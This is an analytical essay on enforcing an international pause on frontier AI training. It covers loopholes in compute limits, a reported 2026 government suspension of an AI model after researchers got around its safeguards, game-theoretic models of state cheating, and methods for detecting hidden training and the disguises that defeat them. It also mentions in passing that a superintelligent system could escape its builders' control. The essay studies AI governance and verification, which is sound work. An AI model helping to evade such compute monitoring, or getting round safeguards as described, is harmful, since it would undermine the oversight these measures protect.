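Many breaches of a pause would result from ambiguity, limited capacity or the passage of time, the causes Chayes and Chayes identify, rather than from attempts to get ahead. A company might miscount its training runs, a small country might lose track of some chips, or a limit that made sense at signing might be out of date two years later. The MIRI draft is detailed enough to show how each cause could lead to problems.

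### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters through search or learning. This covers pre-training, the long first run on general data, and post-training, any later run that refines the model. The draft limits any run to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs to 10²³ FLOP. These limits apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together.

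Suppose a company gets approval for a pre-training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP and three post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. Every run is below its limit, but the model has received 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which would be illegal in a single run. The company could argue that the treaty limits runs, not models. A rival government could reply that the treaty's purpose is to limit what models can do.

An interpreting body would have to decide whether compute accumulates over a model's life. If it does, the body would also have to decide whether a copy that another company modifies inherits the total, and when a heavily retrained model becomes a new one. Even the lower limit is unclear, because the definition covers all post-training, but according to the commentary the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. If the limit applies only to those models, the company's later runs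 could each be ten times larger.

Small runs raise the same problem. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so a company could carry out a hundred of them in a row and reach the prohibited total without showing anyone its code. That would take about two years on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, but little more than a day on 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre, at about 17 minutes per run. Inspectors would probably notice, but they would need a rule that made such a series of runs a violation.

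A company could also use an old model to write training material for a new one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Running the old model doesn't adjust any parameters, so the compute used to write the material would not count towards the limit.

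Forbidden research is harder to define than forbidden training. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly" improve general-purpose AI, but a team working on medical scans might find a training method that also improves chatbots. Under the draft, researchers could ask a special division of the technical body where the boundary lies, and each country would have an agency to receive reports of accidental discoveries.

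The draft handles runs above 10²² better, by limiting companies to techniques on an approved list and having inspectors check the code before training begins. This would settle many doubts before anyone could commit a breach. But the United States and China each have a veto, so a dispute between them about what the rules mean might never end. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about AI agents designed to obey treaties, discusses writing special rules of interpretation and a tribunal into the treaty itself. A tribunal could at least reach a decision, although both powers would find it hard to let outsiders rule on their AI companies.

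The draft also makes ambiguity more dangerous than necessary. It presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and that aim can justify Protective Actions. A company that added up its runs wrongly would therefore fall into the same legal category as a secret project to build superintelligence. The presumption makes sense for a run far above the limit, but not for an honest dispute about counting.

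### Control over companies, clouds and researchers

A government could comply with the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by giving orders to its own agencies. Under a pause, it would also have to control AI companies, the cloud providers that rent out chips, and individual researchers. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happened on its own territory.

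How hard it is to monitor compliance depends on the size of the data centres and the number of people a government has to track. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies.

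A rich state already has models for this kind of supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons ban to private companies. A smaller state might have a few dozen relevant clusters and nobody qualified to inspect them. The other parties could provide the money and trained staff it would need, much as the Multilateral Fund does under the ozone treaty.

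### The June 2026 suspension

The leading AI powers would have to control much stronger companies. In June 2026, the United States showed that it could stop one of these companies from distributing a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic disabled both three days later.

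According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

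The government did not publish the order when it issued it, but sources other than Anthropic also provide evidence of it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal charges. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's 30 June letter ending the export licence requirement. Public access returned the next day.

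The Commerce Department forced the suspension, but Anthropic went further than the order required. It shut out Americans as well because it lacked the means to comply more precisely, a small example of limited capacity in a very rich firm.

The episode is good evidence that Washington can make an American company withdraw a product within hours, over its objections and without a new law. It is much weaker evidence about a pause, because the controls lasted only 18 days and the order concerned access to finished models. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a halt to training. Customers notice at once when a model disappears, but a training run can continue unseen unless someone inspects the data centre.

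The directive's legal basis may not cover training either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never as broadly as in the directive. A ban on training by American staff in an American data centre would probably need a different law.

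The dispute ended much as managerial writers would hope. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor, but worked with officials on a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers tested the filter. But the company negotiated while its best products were off the market and it faced a threat of prosecution, so the enforcement school can also cite the case as support.

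### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Some delays at the start of a pause would be ordinary. A few parties would probably miss the 120-day deadline for moving clusters into declared facilities because the buildings weren't ready. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which parties would declare the largest data centres within 10 days and the next largest in the following 30 days, but they warn that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

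In most of the treaties that Chayes and Chayes discuss, time helps, because governments gradually build up the ability to comply. Under a pause, it would also work against the agreement, because training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly fall in compute that Scher and colleagues assume, the limit that would hold capability constant after five years is

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

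A run of this size would use less than half of the 10²² FLOP below which companies would need no approval, and a cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in about three days. To make the run take two years again, governments would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters to about a fifteenth of one H100, which would probably bring ordinary gaming computers under inspection.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI includes better data and post-training and guesses about 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and suggests the rate might be 60 times.

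| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit needed after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 9.5 × 10²² |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The last figure is roughly what a single H100 can do in a second or two. Training a strong model that quickly seems implausible, so the highest rate probably can't continue for five years. At the lowest rate, the parties could manage with an occasional revision. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about 10 times a year, but its estimates run from 2 to 400 and it describes the method as "quite unreliable".

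A pause would probably slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that their benefits grow with compute. If so, some of the apparently steady invention came from ever larger training runs, which a pause would stop. The ban on research should slow progress further.

But a single discovery can bring progress faster than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. AI could also do some of the research itself, which Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, thinks limits on compute would probably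 become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A treaty that needed a new round of ratification for every change could not keep up with the fall in compute requirements. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The parties would review the whole agreement every three years. Over three years, the compute needed would fall 27-fold if it fell threefold a year, and a thousandfold at Epoch AI's rate.

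The emergency power lets the parties lower the limit quickly, but not when they disagree. If either government blocked a reduction, the old limit would stay in force and permit more capable models every year, so a government that wanted stronger AI would only have to refuse. The parties could instead agree on a schedule of automatic reductions that would continue unless both voted to stop them. The ozone treaty's timetables worked somewhat like this, since a government that did nothing was still bound by the next cut.

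### Which breaches the parties could tolerate

Under the managerial school's own test of acceptable compliance, the parties could tolerate almost no violations involving very large training runs, because a single one might be decisive. Such a violation would also be hard to reverse. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and adds that it could be infeasible to prove to other states that nobody had kept a copy.

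Late paperwork is different, although its importance depends on who is late. Parties would have to update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. In that time, a university with 20 undeclared H100s could train with about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the prohibited level. A data centre with 10,000 could use almost 8 × 10²⁵, nearly 80 times that level. The parties could give the university a few months to register its chips, but they would need to check the data centre within days. If a party gave 13 days' notice of moving some chips instead of the required 14, the response would need to be little more than a letter.

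On the managerial view, no agreement could survive zero tolerance for every violation. Thousands of facilities would file reports under a pause, so mistakes would be constant. If each one led to accusations of a breakout, governments would soon stop admitting errors, and a serious warning would be harder to pick out. Consultation, as in the standing commissions of the strategic arms treaties, lets governments correct errors and keep the agreement.

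A government could present a serious breach as a technical misunderstanding and use the talks to gain time, as Moscow did for years over Krasnoyarsk. One remedy would be to stop the disputed activity before talks begin. The MIRI draft partly does this. Its technical body could order a pause in a worrying training run, and a party that found a run above the limits would have to halt it until the body allowed it to resume. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

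This would work between the United States and China only if the draft were changed so that neither could veto an order against itself. The parties would also need to limit false complaints, because a wrongly accused company would lose some days of work and a rival might accuse it to cause that delay. But if the other parties had found the training run, halting it would leave a government with little to gain by prolonging the talks.

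## Whether states would cheat on a pause, and what could deter them

Halting a disputed training run is possible only if inspectors know about it. A government determined to get ahead would hide its runs, and consultation would not change its mind. Writers on AI disagree about whether any government would want to cheat in this way, and therefore about whether a pause would be a mixed-motive game that needs large penalties.

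### The argument that cheating would not pay

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed governments would need little enforcement. Their title refers to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of a race to build it assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that, if both are true, a race would be disastrous for everyone in it.

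A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to an American AI project might attack American data centres before the project succeeded. In one war game, states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The winner of the race might also lose control of its system, and a system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government and end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

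On this view, a government would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state does better to comply if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other is complying. Verification that is far from perfect could therefore suffice, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war may be "enforcement enough".

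Downs would count fear of war as a very large penalty. The argument is therefore mainly that enforcement need not come from the treaty itself, rather than that enforcement is unnecessary.

The argument also depends heavily on its numbers. The one-in-nine figure follows from making restraint ten times as valuable as a race, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control would be. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence despite the risk. A leader who expected to hold concentrated power might also see it as a benefit rather than a danger.

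### How beliefs about catastrophe change the incentive

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose each government values a lasting lead at 10, a balance with its rival at 6, and either being dominated or a catastrophe at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing carries the same risk of catastrophe whether one state races or both do. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

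If both governments put the risk at 10 per cent:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A races | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

If both put it at 50 per cent:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, a government that cheats on a complying rival gets 9 instead of 6, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. At 50 per cent, it gets only 5 by cheating and would rather comply, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. The incentive to cheat disappears when the risk reaches 40 per cent.

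That threshold depends heavily on how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be. If it valued catastrophe at −50 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 7 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds of catastrophe and still disagree about whether cheating was worthwhile. One optimistic government is also enough to make the agreement fail. If A believed the second table and B the first, B would gain by cheating, and A would race too if it expected this.

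Where cheating does pay, the other parties need a good enough chance of catching it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the usual condition. A rational state complies if

P(caught) ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Here the gain is how much better off a state is if it cheats successfully than if it complies, and the penalty is how much worse off it is if it is caught than if it complies. In the first table the gain is 3. If the penalty is a return to racing, it is 1.5, so the chance of catching a cheat in time would have to be at least two in three to deter cheating. In the second table the gain is negative, so no state needs to be deterred.

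Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give three outcomes for two equally capable states that expect the winner to take everything and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

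A weaker state is harder to keep in a pause, because racing may be its only real chance of winning. If the leader would win a race nine times in ten, then under the model's formulas the follower will keep a mutual pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. The model contains no inspectors or penalties, so it shows when a pause could hold without them.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But signing a declaration and founding an institute require little of a government, so they are weak evidence that it would give up a lead.

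*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, and argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

These writers mostly agree that states would not be tempted to cheat if they were afraid enough, but nobody can show that Washington and Beijing are that afraid. The two governments' conduct in 2026 fits the first table better than the second. It would therefore be unwise to design a pause that assumes nobody would want to cheat.

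### A model in which time runs out

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause could last if states did benefit from cheating. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving AI capabilities but continue safety research. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances and the rest from its own research. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated. Gan takes both time figures from the AI Futures Project and fits the model to them, so they are assumptions rather than findings.

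During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same but chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating one year into the pause would catch the leader in 8.6 months, while one that began two years in would take 5.7 months. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so a longer pause leaves it less time to act, even though neither side has visibly advanced.

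Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on what each government wants. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of strategic control at 4, and assumes that two governments share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Gan also assumes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20 per cent if one cheats and 40 per cent if both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

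| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A state that cheats successfully gains 0.7, and one that is caught in time loses 1.5 because the other side restarts development and both race. By the condition above, a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. This is deterrence in a narrow sense, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

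As the window shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that 32 per cent chance, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring exceeds that limit when the window falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the model supports a pause |
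|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
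| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research reduces the incentive to cheat by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan models a 36-month pause. When monitoring costs are halved, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because a cheat would then need more time than remains before the scheduled restart. This does not mean that deterrence fails at that point.

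Gan also considers the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race brings catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather let a cheater proceed than restart the race, so its threat to resume racing is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and a pause becomes sustainable, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This complicates the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, because greater danger may reduce the temptation to cheat but also makes a threat to resume racing harder to believe.

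Plan A's long pause and Finke's proposed limit on training would both last five years. Gan's main result is less than a third of that, and even 31.8 months is a little over half. Scheduling a longer pause doesn't help. In a variant with slower AI development and a six-year pause, the last supportable month is 19.1, or 27.8 with matched safety research.

But these dates are illustrations and shouldn't be used as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. Some of the other assumptions look pessimistic. For example, monitoring already uses up 57 per cent of what each country gains from cooperating at the start of the pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost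 of each new data centre. If that is right, monitoring would be much cheaper than Gan assumes, although Gan leaves out the security risks of openness, which might matter more.

The model also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position, even though in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. Other assumptions are too favorable to the pause. For example, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and every finding is public and true.

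The most important result is that the window for responding to cheating shrinks as chips accumulate. This suggests that a treaty capping chip production would make the window shrink more slowly.

### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight proposals and ask where detection would fail. They expect that inspectors could control chips at declared sites, if necessary by cutting power to a whole building. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because the supply depends on TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could in principle count everything that leaves them.

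Verification is weakest for existing chips that a party chooses to hide. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. In a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively hiding its chips might keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

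Ownership records narrow the search. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Plan A gives a lower estimate of 1.5 per cent.

Electricity use offers another way to search. Parshall calculates that completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, which would use as much power as 26,000 American homes. A cheat could spread the work over many small sites, each harder to notice, but inspectors would then have more sites to find and more people would know the secret. Parshall estimates how many random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years:

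| Size of the secret run (FLOP) | Inspections a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | About 800 |
| 10²⁶ | About 6,700 |
| 10²⁵ | About 40,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Detecting the largest training runs looks manageable. But as training methods improve, smaller runs become dangerous, and finding those takes the most inspections.

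These estimates assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data. The United States could use the method to catch an American company, but could not rely on it if the Chinese government were running the hidden site and supplying the data. China would have the same problem with the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement. The evidence that inspectors could catch private companies cheating is therefore much better than the evidence that they could catch a government.

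To catch a government cheating, the other side would depend more on its own satellites and spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests examining the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. It warns that a well-guarded site could still escape notice, and that spreading training over many small clusters makes detection harder.

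Inspectors have better tools once they know where the chips are. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to distinguish training from other work by its electricity use. The best disguise they found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A state that used it to cheat in a declared data centre would therefore probably still be caught.

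Monitoring chips doesn't directly reveal research into better AI methods. Scher calls the ban on research one of the weaker parts of MIRI's plan because it looks hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, that few people can currently advance the frontier, and that AI will probably take over some of the research. Automation could make part of the verification easier, since AI researchers, unlike human ones, run entirely on chips.

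### Penalties against a great power

Detection deters only if a government expects something to follow. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Penalty | Size | Speed | Credibility against a great power | Credibility against a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed development | Removes the cheat's head start | Weeks to months | Fair, unless a race looks worse than losing | Fair if the non-party is close to the frontier |
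| Chip and trade restrictions | Small at first | Months to years | Fair | High |
| Broad sanctions | Large, for both sides | Months to years | Low | High against small economies |
| Force | Very large | Days | Low | Higher, unless the state has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally |

Resuming development is the response closest to what sustained the strategic arms treaties. Governments could do so without anyone's permission, and the threat would be believable if their chips were still running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) observes that a verified agreement may look unstable because either side could suddenly leave it, but the advantage of leaving first may also be smaller. However, a restart would only be restorative, in Iklé's sense, and it would end the pause, exposing the injured state to the danger it signed the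 treaty to avoid.

Chip restrictions would work slowly. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware controls, adds only 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up. Halving how fast it copies the leader adds 2.9 months, so guarding research secrets delays the follower more. If the United States cheated, China could not impose effective chip restrictions alone. It would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to act against Washington, which is hard to imagine.

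Broad economic sanctions could be very expensive for either country. But many states trade heavily with both and would harm themselves by joining in, so some would probably refuse. Sanctions also take time to organise and longer to work, so they might come too late to stop a breakout that needed only months.

Military force is fast enough, and destroying a data centre could set a project back a long way if the attacker knew where it was. But the risk of nuclear retaliation makes the threat hard to believe. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state facing permanent subordination might gamble on a limited attack, perhaps cyber or conventional, and hope to contain the war. They may be right. That would make the threat more credible but also make the pause more dangerous, because a mistaken accusation could start a war.

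Plan A tries to create a penalty between sanctions and war. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy chips that the other had built since signing, because those chips would either have remote kill switches or sit in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could destroy the other's data centers without attacking its homeland. That threat is more believable than a threat to bomb Virginia or Beijing. Destroying the chips would also remove much of the extra compute that shortens Gan's response window. But it would not affect hidden chips, and a government planning a breakout might disable its rival's chips first. The two countries would also have to agree to the arrangement before any dispute began, and each would have to accept that its rival could destroy a large investment.

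### States outside the agreement

Managerial methods, such as asking a state to explain a breach or helping it comply, are of little use with a state that never joins, because it has no obligations to keep. Such a state could still defeat the purpose of the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

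MIRI describes several other ways non-parties could weaken a pause. They could hire researchers whose work had become illegal at home, or host secret projects for a member state. Their companies could sell better AI services than members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments against the agreement. Members would also have to pay to monitor non-parties, which would burden small countries most while the coalition was new.

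Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would offer non-parties access to its computing clusters for approved uses, along with technical help for poorer countries. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. These restrictions resemble the trade provisions that helped the ozone treaty gain members. A state that moved towards superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and then the draft's Protective Actions.

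These penalties are much more credible against most non-parties than against the United States or China. A state without chip factories could not easily replace what the coalition withheld, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. It would probably also depend on trade with one or both of those countries. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme to show how governments can respond to states that pursue dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and inspectors still can't account for Iran's enriched uranium.

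The coalition could not control the supply of chips without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would have to join early, and they could demand a lot in return. Even with them as members, the coalition's advantage would last only as long as frontier AI needed chips that very few factories can make. MIRI acknowledges that non-parties could keep improving both chips and algorithms, and that after many years even a state with little compute might overcome the coalition's lead.
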